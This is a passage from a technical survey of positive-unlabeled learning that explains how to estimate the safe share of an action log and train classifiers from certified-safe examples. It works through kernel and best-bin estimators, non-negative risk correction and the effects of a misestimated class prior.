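The 2010 estimator is also impractical to compute. *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions* (Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari, 2016) replaced the search over regions with a direct test of each candidate value π. The test subtracts π times the certificates from the pool and rescales, as in the formula for p₋. The result is a genuine distribution as long as π is at most κ. Above κ, it has negative parts, like the −20% for type A, and it moves further from every genuine distribution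 as π increases.

To measure that distance, they use a kernel, a function that scores how similar two cases are, and represent each distribution by the average similarity of its cases to any given case. With samples, they look for the nearest genuine distribution among weighted averages of the observed cases, where the weights are not negative and add up to one. This is a standard optimization problem. Sampling noise makes the distance slightly positive even below κ, so they need a threshold. One rule stops when the distance exceeds a set value, and another stops when the slope of the distance curve does. The slope never decreases, so a binary search can find where it crosses the threshold.

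Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that the estimates from both rules converge to the true share, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the smaller sample's size. They assume separability, a condition adapted from anchor sets. It requires some function, smooth in the kernel's sense, whose average over unsafe cases is near its minimum and whose average over safe cases is clearly higher. If the average over unsafe cases comes near the minimum without reaching it, some error may remain however much data there is. With the threshold they analyze, the distance rule also returns a value at or above the true one with high probability, so it too errs toward accepting too much.

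### Comparing scores

Many later estimators first train a classifier to separate verified positives from the unlabeled pool, which reduces each case to a single score, and then compare the two sets of scores. For example, *A Flexible Procedure for Mixture Proportion Estimation in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Lin, 2018) applies methods from multiple testing to the scores. Statisticians who run thousands of tests at once estimate how many null hypotheses are true from the distribution of the results, and verified positives can be treated as the true nulls.

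Best-bin estimation, which Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning*, introduced, looks only at the top of the ranking. It runs on held-out cases that the classifier has not seen in training:

1. For each possible threshold, find the share of certificates and the share of pool entries that score above it, and divide the pool share by the certificate share.
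2. Add a margin for sampling error, which is larger when few certificates score above the threshold.
3. Pick the threshold where the ratio plus its margin is smallest.
4. Return the ratio at that threshold, without the margin.

Without the margin, a single case could by chance make the estimate zero. If the highest-scoring case is a certificate, then at that threshold the pool share is zero and so is the ratio. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses best-bin estimation to find a share of positives, but its summary of the method takes the minimum without the margin, so code that follows the summary could return an estimate of zero.

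The margin also has a drawback. The original example can illustrate it, with a classifier that ranks A above B above C, samples that match the true shares exactly, and a 10% allowed chance that the sampling limits fail.

| Types above the threshold | Ratio | Ratio plus margin, 200 certificates and 1,000 pool entries | Ratio plus margin, 2,000 and 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.800 | 1.032 | 0.873 |
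| A and B | 0.844 | 0.999 | 0.893 |
| A, B and C | 1.000 | 1.139 | 1.044 |

With the larger samples, the method picks type A alone and returns 0.8. With the smaller ones, it picks both A and B, because more certificates give a steadier ratio, and returns 0.844. This small overestimate raises type B's probability of being safe to 90.5%, just over the cutoff.

Garg and colleagues prove that the estimate's error shrinks at a rate of one over the square root of the smaller sample's size if there is a "pure positive bin", meaning that a fixed share of the safe cases and no unsafe ones score above some threshold. If unsafe cases also score above the best threshold, the estimate can be too high by (1 − π) times the share of unsafe cases above it divided by the share of safe cases above it. In the overlapping version this is 0.2 × 0.2 / 0.6 = 0.067, the same gap as before. Using scores makes the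 calculation easier, but it can't produce a pure region if the features don't contain one.

Unlike Elkan and Noto's average, the method doesn't need accurate probabilities, only a classifier that ranks mostly safe cases at the top. When Garg and colleagues trained an image classifier to separate certificates from the pool, the share of safe cases at the top fell as training went on, probably because the classifier was learning to classify the pool's safe entries as unlabeled. They therefore alternate between estimating π and training the classifier with that share of the pool left out, dropping the entries it scores as most likely to be safe. In their image experiments, this raised the share of safe cases at the top as training went on. They report that the combination beat earlier methods on image and text data.

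### How large the errors are

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, compared five estimators on nine real datasets, with 800, 1,600 or 3,200 cases. They used a quarter, half or three quarters of one class as the verified examples and put everything else in the pool. Because they knew all the labels, they could measure how far each estimate was from the true share.

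| Estimator | Average absolute error |
|---|---|
| AlphaMax (Jain and colleagues) | 0.116 |
| Kernel method, version 2 | 0.117 |
| Kernel method, version 1 | 0.146 |
| Slope of the classifier's error curve (Scott) | 0.157 |
| Elkan and Noto | 0.311 |

Even the smallest of these errors is large for a screening system. In the original example, an estimate of 0.9 instead of 0.8 would put type B at 96% safe. The averages also combine overestimates and underestimates, though one may do much more harm than the other.

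More data often, but not always, reduced the error. On one dataset, the first version of the kernel method's error fell from 0.255 with 800 cases to 0.054 with 3,200, while on another it rose from 0.173 to 0.260. On a third dataset, the second version's error stayed at about 0.12 regardless of sample size. If the error doesn't shrink with more data, irreducibility may not hold, though a poorly suited kernel or threshold could have the same effect.

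### Replacing irreducibility

Yao and colleagues propose regrouping, which deliberately changes the problem. It takes a region where unsafe cases are rare relative to safe ones and counts all the unsafe cases there as positive. No negatives remain in that region, so it becomes an anchor set for the new problem. The new share is too high by (1 − π) times the fraction of unsafe cases that were relabeled, but this error can be smaller than the original one. In the overlapping version, regrouping type A gives 0.84, which is closer to the true 0.8 than the original estimate of 0.867.

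Nobody knows which cases in the region are unsafe, so the practical version copies entries from the pool. A classifier picks the 10% of the pool that looks most like the certificates, and the researchers add copies of those entries to the certificates before running any existing estimator. This reduced the average error of all five estimators, for example from 0.116 to 0.100 for AlphaMax and from 0.146 to 0.121 for the first kernel method.

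Zhu and colleagues object that the theory does not cover the practical version. Copying pool entries adds safe cases as well as unsafe ones to the certificates, and they prove that this lowers the estimate even when irreducibility holds and no correction is needed. Suppose the pool and certificate samples are equally large and the copied entries are all type A. Type A's share of the certificates rises from 0.6 to 0.636. In the overlapping version the estimate falls from 0.867 to 0.817, an improvement. In the original example it falls from the correct 0.8 to 0.754. An estimate that is too low is the less harmful error for a screening system, but the improvement comes partly from lowering an estimate that was usually too high.

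Their own replacement for irreducibility is a condition on a single region. If S is any region where safe cases occur and s is the highest safe probability within it, then

π = s × (smallest value of pᵤ(x) / p₊(x) within S)

Irreducibility is the special case where S covers everything and s is 100%. In the overlapping version, all three types of action give 0.8: 0.923 × 0.867 for type A, 0.857 × 0.933 for type B, and 0.4 × 2 for type C. So knowing how safe one type is would be enough, even if it isn't the safest.

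They turn this into a procedure called subsampling. Someone with outside knowledge supplies an upper limit on the probability that each kind of case is safe, using 100% where nothing better is available. The procedure then keeps each pool entry with a probability equal to its limit, runs an existing estimator on what is left, and multiplies the result by the fraction kept. In the overlapping version, a limit of 92.3% for type A recovers 0.8 exactly. A looser limit of 95% gives 0.823, which is still better than 0.867. If every limit is a true upper limit, the procedure's target value lies between π and κ.

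Zhu and colleagues tested this in cases where irreducibility fails. In one experiment they simulated 50,000 detector readings of cesium-137 and 50,000 of a mixture with background radiation, and based their limits on what physicists know about the background. In another they used images of handwritten digits and hid some of the positive images among the negatives. The true share of positives was 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. TIcE, one of the four estimators, is Bekker and Davis's method, which uses a decision tree to look for a purely positive region. DEDPUL compares the distributions of classifier scores.

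| Estimator | Radiation: alone | Regrouped | Subsampled | Digits: alone | Regrouped | Subsampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DEDPUL | 0.045 | 0.117 | 0.013 | 0.047 | 0.085 | 0.028 |
| Elkan and Noto | 0.034 | 0.118 | 0.027 | 0.231 | 0.175 | 0.166 |
| Kernel method | 0.163 | 0.076 | 0.042 | 0.041 | 0.063 | 0.017 |
| TIcE | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.019 | 0.090 | 0.073 | 0.048 |

Used alone, all four estimators overestimated the share of positives on average in both experiments, as the theory predicts. Subsampling had the smallest error in every case, but it used information that the others lacked. In the digits experiment, this was a labeled dataset with examples of both classes in almost the same proportions as the pool. Counting the positives in that dataset would have given the true share to within about 0.013. The radiation result is more convincing because the extra information there was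 general knowledge about background radiation. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that each application may need its own limits.

### What can be tested

The data generally can't show whether irreducibility holds, as Kanamori, Hirose and Yamamoto (2026) explain in *Identifiability and Estimation for Unlabeled Finite Mixtures under Marginal Independence*. The pool and the certificates determine only κ, but irreducibility concerns the unsafe distribution, which can't be calculated without π. Anchor sets are even harder to confirm, because no finite sample can prove that unsafe cases never occur in a region. Yao and colleagues made the same point about irreducibility in 2020.

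Kanamori and colleagues instead assume that two features are statistically independent within a class, which has consequences a researcher can check. Suppose a payment log records each payment's size (large or small) and time (day or night). Among safe payments, 64% are small and by day, 16% are large and by day, 16% are small and by night, and 4% are large and by night. Unsafe payments are spread evenly, 25% in each group, so their time and size are unrelated. If 80% of the pool is safe, the smallest ratio is 0.878, and κ is again too high. But subtracting safe payments as 87.8% of the pool leaves an "unsafe" distribution with no small daytime payments, in which time and size are strongly related. Time and size are independent in the remainder only if 80% is subtracted.

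Their estimator uses samples to find the combination of the observed datasets in which the two features are closest to independent, measuring the remaining dependence with a kernel, and then checks the result on held-out data. Strong dependence there is evidence against the assumption, so the assumption can be tested, unlike irreducibility, though passing the check doesn't prove it true. The check is very weak with only two binary features, because independence then reduces to one equation in one unknown, π, and some value may satisfy it even if the assumption is false. Features with more categories give more equations, which a single value of π is unlikely to satisfy by chance.

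A more direct test is to review some actions of one type and record the failures as well as the passes. Zhu and colleagues mention annotators who can fully label only part of the feature space, and their formula shows why that is enough. Suppose reviewers pick 100 type A entries at random from the pool in the original example, reach a verdict on all of them, and find none unsafe. They can then be 95% confident that at least 97% of type A actions are safe. If the samples are large enough to pin down the ratio of 0.8, π must be at least 0.97 × 0.8 = 0.776. Together with κ, this puts π between 0.776 and 0.8. The probability that an action is safe is then at least 97% for type A, 83% for type B and 32% for type C.

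## Measuring error without negative examples

Given a value for π, an engineer can also estimate a classifier's error rate without any identified unsafe cases. The classifier can err by refusing safe cases or by accepting unsafe ones. Under SCAR, the engineer can estimate how often it refuses safe cases from the certified cases, and how often it accepts unsafe ones by a subtraction much like the one that recovered the unsafe distribution.

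### Counting the unsafe cases that a classifier accepts

Suppose a classifier accepts types A and B in the three-type example and refuses type C. It accepts 90% of the certified cases, so it accepts about 90% of all safe cases. Safe cases make up 80% of the pool, so the safe cases it accepts make up 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the pool. It accepts 76% of the pool in total, so the remaining 4% must be unsafe cases. It also refuses 10% of the safe cases, which make up 8% of the pool. The total error is 0.04 + 0.08 = 0.12, the same as the error counted with every label known.

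| Types accepted | Share of pool accepted | Share of certified cases accepted | Unsafe and accepted | Safe and refused | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.48 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| A and B | 0.76 | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| All | 1 | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Multiplying the "unsafe and accepted" column by nine before adding gives the costs in the first section, 0.32 for type A alone and 0.44 for A and B.

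The same calculation works for any loss, meaning any numerical penalty for a classifier's output on a case. Write R for an average loss, with a subscript for the group of cases and a superscript for the label that we pretend they have. So R₊⁻ is the average loss on safe cases if we treat them as unsafe. The pool is a mixture, so treating all of it as unsafe gives

Rᵤ⁻ = π R₊⁻ + (1 − π) R₋⁻

The last term is the loss on the unsafe cases, and moving the other term across isolates it:

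(1 − π) R₋⁻ = Rᵤ⁻ − π R₊⁻

Adding the loss on safe cases gives the total:

R = π R₊⁺ + Rᵤ⁻ − π R₊⁻

Every term on the right is an average over certified cases or over the pool. The formula is called the unbiased risk estimator, where "risk" means average loss and "unbiased" means that the estimates average out to the true value over many samples. It needs the correct π and certified cases that represent all safe cases. If reviewers certify some kinds of safe cases more often than others, the certified cases need weights. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) uses the formula to adapt language models to a user's preferences when there is no representative set of negative examples.

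The estimate is noisier than one from labeled data because it is a small difference between two large numbers. With 200 certified cases and a separate pool of 1,000, an estimate that 4% of the pool is unsafe and accepted has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. If reviewers had labeled all 1,000 pool entries, the standard error would be 0.6 points.

The pool also has to be the full mixture, including the certified entries. Wang and colleagues show that removing them introduces a bias equal to the change in the safe share times the difference between R₊⁻ and R₋⁻. In the log from the first section, the safe share drops from 80% to 75%, and the classifier accepts 90% of safe cases and 20% of unsafe ones, so the bias is −0.05 × 0.7 = −0.035. The estimated error is then 0.085 instead of 0.12, and the estimated share that is unsafe and accepted drops from 4% to 0.5%. An engineer can change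 the weights instead of putting the certified entries back. For this log, the loss on unsafe cases is 0.8 times the average over the remaining entries minus 0.6 times the average over the certified ones, which gives the correct value, 0.8 × 0.725 − 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.04.

### Losses that allow training

Counting mistakes is fine for testing a finished classifier but not for training one. Training usually proceeds by small adjustments, most of which leave the number of mistakes unchanged, so the count doesn't show which adjustments help. Engineers therefore train on a smoother "surrogate" loss that depends on the classifier's score t, where a positive score means accept. The loss is ℓ(t) for a safe case and ℓ(−t) for an unsafe one.

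du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama, in *Analysis of Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2014), started from a shorter version of the formula:

R = 2π R₊⁺ + Rᵤ⁻ − π

For a classifier that accepts A and B, this is 2 × 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.76 − 0.8, or 0.12. Only the first two terms depend on the classifier, and both are ordinary losses. Software that can weight one class more heavily than another, such as a standard support vector machine, can therefore train on certified cases as one class and the pool as the other, with the certified cases weighted by 2π.

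The shortcut relies on R₊⁻ = 1 − R₊⁺, which holds for counts because a safe case that isn't refused is accepted. A surrogate loss has to satisfy the same condition, called symmetry:

ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) = 1

The hinge loss, which support vector machines normally use, does not have this property. It falls in a straight line as the score rises, then stays at zero once the score reaches 1. Using it in the shortcut adds a penalty of π times the average of ℓ(t) + ℓ(−t) over the safe cases. This penalty is constant for scores between −1 and 1 and grows outside that range, so training discourages the classifier from giving safe cases scores above 1. The penalty also grows with π. When most of the pool is safe, the classifier can minimize the total loss by giving every case a score of 1, which means accepting everything.

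du Plessis and colleagues demonstrated this with images of handwritten digits, where "0" was positive and another digit was negative. They reduced each image to two features and compared the hinge loss with the ramp loss, a symmetric alternative that levels off for very negative scores. When 80% of the pool was positive and the other digit was "3", the ramp loss gave an error of 4.1% and the hinge loss 16.5%. With 90% positives, the hinge loss had an error of just under 10% for all nine pairs of digits, which is about what a classifier that accepts everything would get. The ramp loss had errors between 1.4% and 8.9%. An error of 10% may look respectable, but in a screening system this classifier would let through every unsafe case.

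Symmetric losses have a drawback of their own. Training is easiest when the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, because then, if the score is a linear function of the parameters, there are no poor solutions to get stuck in. If two functions add up to a constant and one curves upward, the other has to curve downward, so a symmetric loss can't be convex. In *Convex Formulation for Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2015), the same three researchers avoided the problem by using different losses for the two groups. A pool case contributes ℓ(−t), as before. A certified case contributes π times ℓ(t) − ℓ(−t), which is just the full formula without the shortcut. The total is convex if ℓ is convex and

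ℓ(t) − ℓ(−t) = −t

since the certified part is then a straight line. The hinge loss fails this condition too. The researchers proposed a "double hinge" loss instead, with one more straight segment, and found it about as accurate as the non-convex method at a much lower computing cost.

| Loss, where z is t for safe cases and −t for unsafe ones | Formula | Symmetric | Difference is −t | Bounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
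| Ramp | max(0, min(1, (1 − z)/2)) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Sigmoid | 1 / (1 + eᶻ) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Logistic | ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ) | No | Yes | No |
| Squared | (z − 1)² / 4 | No | Yes | No |
| Double hinge | max(0, (1 − z)/2, −z) | No | Yes | No |
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − z) | No | No | No |

The full formula is unbiased for all of these losses, including the hinge. Symmetry only determines whether the shortcut is valid, and the other condition only determines whether training is a convex problem. Any of the losses can also be made symmetric. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025), which extends the approach to more than two classes, does this by taking half the difference between ℓ(z) and ℓ(−z), adding a constant and clipping the result to a fixed range. This turns the hinge loss into a form of ramp loss, which is not convex.

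Convexity matters less for neural networks. Their scores are not linear in their parameters, so training is non-convex whatever the loss.

### When the estimate falls below zero

Suppose that 80% of the pool is safe, and that a classifier accepts 70% of the pool and 96% of the certified cases it was trained on. The estimated share of the pool that is unsafe and accepted is 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.96 = −0.068, or −6.8%. This is impossible, because a classifier that really accepted 96% of all safe cases would accept at least 76.8% of the pool.

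Chance can explain a small part of such a gap. With 200 certified cases and a pool of 1,000, the estimate would be negative in about 3% of samples for the rule that accepts A and B, and in about half of samples for the rule that accepts only A, where the true value is zero.

But a flexible classifier can also memorize the certified cases. Suppose this one accepts 85% of safe cases outside its training data and 10% of unsafe ones. It then accepts 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 70% of the pool, as observed, and its true error is 14%, with 12% from rejecting safe cases and 2% from accepting unsafe ones. But it rejects only 4% of the certified cases it was trained on, so the error estimated from those is 0.8 × 0.04 + (0.70 − 0.8 × 0.96) = −3.6%. Using held-out certified cases would remove most of the discrepancy, because the classifier accepts only 85% of them, and 0.70 − 0.8 × 0.85 gives the correct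 2% for accepted unsafe cases.

In the extreme case, a network could memorize the certified training cases and accept only those. It would refuse no certified case and accept no pool case, so its estimated error would be 0 + 0 − 0.8 = −80%. On new data, it would refuse almost every safe case, so its true error would be about 80%. Because training minimizes the estimate, a more flexible network can get closer to this useless solution.

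The subtracted term, π R₊⁻, causes the trouble. *Collective Loss Function for Positive and Unlabeled Learning* (2020) points out that raising this term reduces the total just as effectively as lowering the pool's loss does. Higher scores on certified cases naturally raise it, because they increase R₊⁻ while reducing R₊⁺. With a bounded loss, the total can't go below −π. With the logistic loss, the total has no lower bound, because the certified part of the formula is −π times the average score. When π is 0.8, raising the scores of the certified cases by 10 lowers that part by 8.

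Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, showed this in a small network trained to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones. They gave it 100 labeled even digits and 59,900 unlabeled digits, and compared it with the same network trained on 100 even and 50 odd digits. The network had hundreds of times as many parameters as there were labeled digits. With the unbiased estimator, the estimated risk on the training data kept falling until it was negative. The risk on test data was at first lower than the ordinarily trained network's but ended up higher. A linear model trained on the same data did not have the problem.

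### Stopping at zero

Kiryo and colleagues replace the estimated loss on unsafe cases with zero whenever it is negative:

R = π R₊⁺ + max(0, Rᵤ⁻ − π R₊⁻)

In the example, this raises the estimated error from −3.6% to 3.2%, still far below the true 14%. Even with the correction, the training data don't give a reliable estimate of a classifier's error. It only ensures that pushing the estimated loss on unsafe cases below zero no longer improves the training objective.

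Neural networks usually train on small random batches of data, and the researchers' algorithm applies the correction to each batch:

1. Shuffle the certified cases and the pool, and divide both into batches.
2. For each batch, calculate Rᵤ⁻ − π R₊⁻.
3. If the result is above a tolerance −β, adjust the network to reduce the whole estimate, as in ordinary training.
4. If it is below −β, adjust the network in the direction that raises Rᵤ⁻ − π R₊⁻, with the size of the step multiplied by γ, a number between 0 and 1.

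The last step pushes the network back, which undoes some of the memorizing, whereas the formula's maximum with zero would only ignore the batch's estimated loss on unsafe cases. Setting β to its largest allowed value turns this correction off. The main experiments used β = 0 and γ = 1. Small batches give noisier estimates, so the correction takes effect more often than it would on the whole dataset. The average of the corrected batch values is never lower than the corrected value for the full data.

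The price of the correction is a bias. Since the corrected estimate is never below the unbiased one, it is too high on average. For a fixed classifier and a loss between 0 and 1, the chance that the correction takes effect is at most

exp(−2a² / (π² / n₊ + 1 / nᵤ))

where a is the true value of (1 − π) R₋⁻, and n₊ and nᵤ are the numbers of certified and pool cases. For the rule that accepts A and B, a is 0.04. The limit is 47% with 200 certified cases and a pool of 1,000, and about 0.05% with ten times as much of both. The actual chance is much smaller, about 3% for the smaller samples, and the resulting bias is only about 0.03 percentage points. Kiryo and colleagues also prove that for symmetric losses, and a pool much larger than the certified set, the corrected estimate has a lower average squared error than the unbiased one.

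These results require some loss on unsafe cases, so they don't apply to a rule that accepts no unsafe cases, for which a = 0. For the rule that accepts only type A, with 200 certified cases and a pool of 1,000, the corrected estimate of the share of the pool that is unsafe and accepted would average 1.3%, though the true share is zero. This bias shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, but for a screening system it errs on the side of caution.

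The main experiments used four datasets: the handwritten digits, a large artificial dataset called epsilon, newsgroup posts, and small photographs divided into vehicles and animals. The certified set was 1,000 randomly chosen positives, and the pool was the entire training set. For comparison, the researchers trained the same networks on those 1,000 positives and between 250 and 563 labeled negatives, depending on the dataset. The unbiased estimator overfitted on all four datasets, and the corrected one did not. The corrected estimator also beat this ordinary training on three datasets and was about level with it on the newsgroup posts. Each pool was between 40% and 50% positive, so the results give little evidence of how the estimators would do on a pool that is 80% or 95% safe.

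Later work has kept the formula but often changed how it handles negative values. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) calls cutting the estimate off at zero ad hoc and lists taking its absolute value as another remedy. It proposes a replacement for the whole objective, meant to stay stable without such fixes. *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data* keeps the cutoff but addresses pools with few positives. There π R₊⁺ is close to zero, so the pool dominates training, and the paper uses a loss that gives more weight to cases the classifier still gets wrong. In *A Closer Look to Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2025), Dai, Hou and colleagues group the unbiased and corrected estimators as methods that approximate the risk of fully supervised learning, in contrast to methods that guess a label for each unlabeled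 case.

### How many labeled negatives the pool is worth

In the experiments with the corrected estimator, the pool was worth more than several hundred labeled negatives on three of the datasets. Niu, du Plessis and colleagues (2016), in *Theoretical Comparisons of Positive-Unlabeled Learning against Positive-Negative Learning*, had already worked out when to expect this. They derived upper limits on how much worse a trained classifier is than the best one of its type. For ordinary supervised learning with n₊ positives and n₋ negatives, the limit is a constant times

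π / √n₊ + (1 − π) / √n₋

For PU learning with the same positives and nᵤ unlabeled cases, it is the same constant times

2π / √n₊ + 1 / √nᵤ

The factor of 2 is there because the PU formula uses the positives twice, once to measure the loss on safe cases and again in the subtraction. Taking π / √n₊ away from both expressions shows that the limit for PU learning is lower exactly when

π / √n₊ + 1 / √nᵤ < (1 − π) / √n₋

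Suppose π is 0.8 and there are 1,000 certified cases and 10,000 pool cases. The left side is 0.0253 + 0.01 = 0.0353, which equals the right side when n₋ = (0.2 / 0.0353)², or about 32. So by these limits, 32 labeled unsafe cases, used with the same 1,000 certified ones, would do as well as the 10,000 unlabeled ones. Even an unlimited pool would do only as well as 62.5 labeled unsafe cases, because the noise from the certified cases would remain.

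A random audit of a log that is 80% safe would find about 32 unsafe actions in the first 160 entries. To certify 1,000 actions as safe, it would check about 1,250 entries and find about 250 unsafe ones. Discarding those unsafe examples and relying on the unlabeled pool instead would be a mistake.

The pool is much more useful when few of its cases are safe. With the same numbers of certified and pool cases, matching the pool would take about 375 labeled unsafe cases at π = 0.5 and about 2,400 at π = 0.2. A smaller π makes the subtraction smaller, so less of the noise in the certified cases gets into the estimated loss on unsafe cases. Unsafe cases also make up more of the total error, so ordinary supervised learning needs more of them to measure it accurately.

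Niu and colleagues also considered learning from labeled negatives and unlabeled data, without any labeled positives. With an unlimited pool, either this method or PU learning has a tighter upper limit on error than ordinary supervised learning, except when the numbers balance exactly. If π is 0.8 and there are 1,000 certified safe cases and 100 known unsafe ones, it is better to train on the 100 unsafe cases and the pool, because most of the pool is safe and can stand in for the safe cases.

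The theory was tested on artificial data with 45 positives and 5 negatives. At π = 0.5, the formula predicts that PU learning overtakes ordinary learning once there are more than 45 unlabeled cases. With 100 unlabeled cases, it predicts that PU learning is better when π is below about 0.58. In both experiments, the error curves crossed close to the predicted points. Results on nine benchmark datasets, with 25 positives and 5 negatives, also agreed well with the theory, though extra unlabeled data clearly helped only PU learning.

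The comparison is between upper bounds on the error, so a method with a smaller upper bound can still do worse on a particular dataset. It assumes that π is known exactly, that the positives are a fair sample and that both kinds of mistake count equally. It also assumes the set of possible classifiers is simple enough for the error to shrink in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size, so it doesn't cover a network that can memorize its training data.

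### Using the wrong value of π

Suppose someone uses an assumed value π̂ in place of the true π. The estimator then gives a case with features x an apparent safe probability of

π̂ p₊(x) / pᵤ(x) = (π̂ / π) × η(x)

Accepting when this estimate is above a cutoff t means accepting when the true safe probability is above t × π / π̂. Overestimating π therefore lowers the cutoff on the true probability, and underestimating π raises it. In the three-type example, where π is 0.8, the effect depends strongly on t.

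| Assumed value of π | True cutoff when 90% is intended | Accepted | True cutoff when 50% is intended | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 102.9% | None | 57.1% | A and B |
| 0.75 | 96.0% | A | 53.3% | A and B |
| 0.80 | 90.0% | A | 50.0% | A and B |
| 0.85 | 84.7% | A and B | 47.1% | A and B |
| 0.90 | 80.0% | A and B | 44.4% | A and B |

Type B actions are 85.7% safe, so assuming 0.85 instead of 0.8 lets them through at the 90% cutoff. Any assumed value from 0.47 to 1 gives the right decisions at the 50% cutoff, but only values between 0.72 and 0.84 do at the 90% cutoff. The best two estimators in the comparison by Yao and colleagues were off by an average of about 0.12, and an error that large in either direction falls outside the narrower range.

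The estimate of a classifier's error is wrong in the same direction, so it can't be used to detect the mistake. If π̂ is 0.85, the estimated share of the pool that is unsafe but accepted by the rule that accepts A and B is 0.76 − 0.85 × 0.9, or −0.5%. The corrected estimator would give zero, even though the rule accepts 40 unsafe actions in every 1,000 actions in the pool.

du Plessis and colleagues reached a more reassuring conclusion in 2014. They showed that when both mistakes count equally, training with π̂ has the same effect as training an ordinary classifier for data in which the share of positives is

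(2π̂ − π) / (2π̂ − 2π + 1)

They call this the effective class prior. If π is 0.8 and π̂ is 0.85, the effective prior is 0.818, so an error of five points shrinks to less than two. If π is 0.2 and π̂ is 0.25, it is 0.273, and the error grows to more than seven points. They conclude that a rough estimate is good enough when most of the pool is positive, and that an overestimate then does less harm than an underestimate. Training fails completely if π̂ is half of π or less, because labeling everything negative then gives the lowest estimated error.

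None of this holds for a strict cutoff. If accepting an unsafe case is weighted nine times as heavily as refusing a safe one, training fails when π̂ is nine tenths of π or less, instead of half or less. In the example, that happens at 0.72, where refusing type A has the same estimated loss as accepting it. Overestimating π by just over 0.04 makes the classifier accept type B.

Experiments on wrong values of π̂ mostly use equal costs as well. Kiryo and colleagues trained their networks with π̂ between 80% and 120% of the true value. On the handwritten digits, larger errors gave worse results, and underestimates did more harm than overestimates. On the other three datasets, a value 10% too high did about as well as the true one or better. A value 20% too high was best on the photographs but did worse than the true one on the newsgroup posts. Kiryo and colleagues suggest that a larger π̂ makes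 the estimated loss on unsafe cases negative sooner, so the correction starts earlier and limits overfitting. But a larger π̂ also makes the classifier accept more cases. With equal costs, less overfitting can make up for that, but if wrong acceptances are much worse than wrong rejections, it would be better to limit overfitting in some other way.

*Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning from Positive Unlabeled (PU) Data* (2024) reports more sensitivity, with even small errors in π noticeably reducing performance in its experiments. It notes that the bias in the estimated risk is roughly proportional to the error in π. The bias is (π̂ − π) × (R₊⁺ − R₊⁻), which for the rule that accepts A and B is 0.05 × (0.1 − 0.9), or −4 percentage points.

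Errors in estimating π, the share of safe cases, can compound if that share changes between training and use. One method in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with Arbitrary Positive Shift* (2020) adjusts for the change by multiplying by the unsafe share in use divided by the unsafe share in training, so it needs two values of π. If both values are 0.5, the ratio is 1, and it is still 1 if both are estimated as 0.6. But if π is estimated as 0.6 for training and 0.4 for use, the unsafe shares become 0.4 and 0.6, and the ratio becomes 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5. In tests with estimates up to 20% off, that method always did worst when the training value was too high and the later one too low. Datasets with richer features, taken from networks already trained on other data, were less affected.

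A small audit can estimate π accurately enough for a strict cutoff. In the previous section, the review of 100 type A entries put π between 0.776 and 0.8. Any assumed value in that range gives a true cutoff between 90% and 92.8%, and the classifier accepts type A and refuses type B.

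## What can be guaranteed from positive examples, with and without unlabeled data

The error estimates so far have all depended on π. It is not needed if one of the available classifiers makes no mistakes, even if nobody knows which one. Enough verified examples and unlabeled data then lead to a classifier with a small error. For some simple families of classifiers, the verified examples are enough on their own.

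### Certified examples alone

Suppose an action has a single feature, a number between 0 and 1, and the safe actions are exactly those whose number lies in some interval, such as 0.2 to 0.7. The engineer knows that the safe values form an interval but not where it starts or ends. A cautious classifier accepts everything in the range from the smallest certified value to the largest. The true interval contains this whole range, so the classifier never accepts an unsafe action, but it refuses the safe actions outside it. With certificates for 200 randomly chosen safe actions, it refuses about 1% of safe actions on average, and less than 2.4% with 95% probability.

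The classifier doesn't need SCAR to avoid accepting unsafe actions. If reviewers certified only values from 0.3 to 0.4, it would refuse most safe actions but accept no unsafe ones. However, the safe values must form a single interval. If they run from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.5 to 0.7, the classifier accepts every unsafe action between 0.4 and 0.5, and more certificates won't correct this.

The same argument works for any family of classifiers that is closed under intersection. This means that for any two classifiers in the family, the family also contains the one that accepts only what both accept. Some classifier in the family is then the smallest that accepts every certified case, and it accepts nothing outside the true safe set. Natarajan (1989), in *Some Results on Learning*, proved that this condition is necessary as well as sufficient if the learner has to pick a classifier from the family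 and must never accept an unsafe case. The result dates from 1987. It also requires that the family not be too large. For a family of N classifiers, the proof gives

h × (ln N + ln h)

as a sufficient number of certificates for the error to be at most 1/h, with probability at least 1 − 1/h. For a million classifiers and an error of 1%, that is about 1,840 certificates.

Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025), in *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, trace learning from positives alone to E. M. Gold's 1967 work. Gold studied a learner that sees the sentences of a language one after another, never sees a non-sentence, and must eventually settle on the right language. Gold proved that no learner can always succeed if the possible languages include every finite language and at least one infinite language that contains them all. If the learner guesses the infinite language when the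 true one is finite, no sentence will ever contradict the guess. But if it always guesses the finite set of sentences it has seen so far, it will never arrive at the infinite language.

### Two intervals instead of one

Suppose that the safe values form at most two intervals. With 200 certificates there are 199 gaps between neighboring certified values, and unsafe actions could lie in any one of them. For each gap, the family contains a classifier that rejects that gap and accepts everything else between the outermost certified values. Rejecting two gaps would make three intervals, which the family doesn't allow, so it has no smallest classifier that accepts every certified value.

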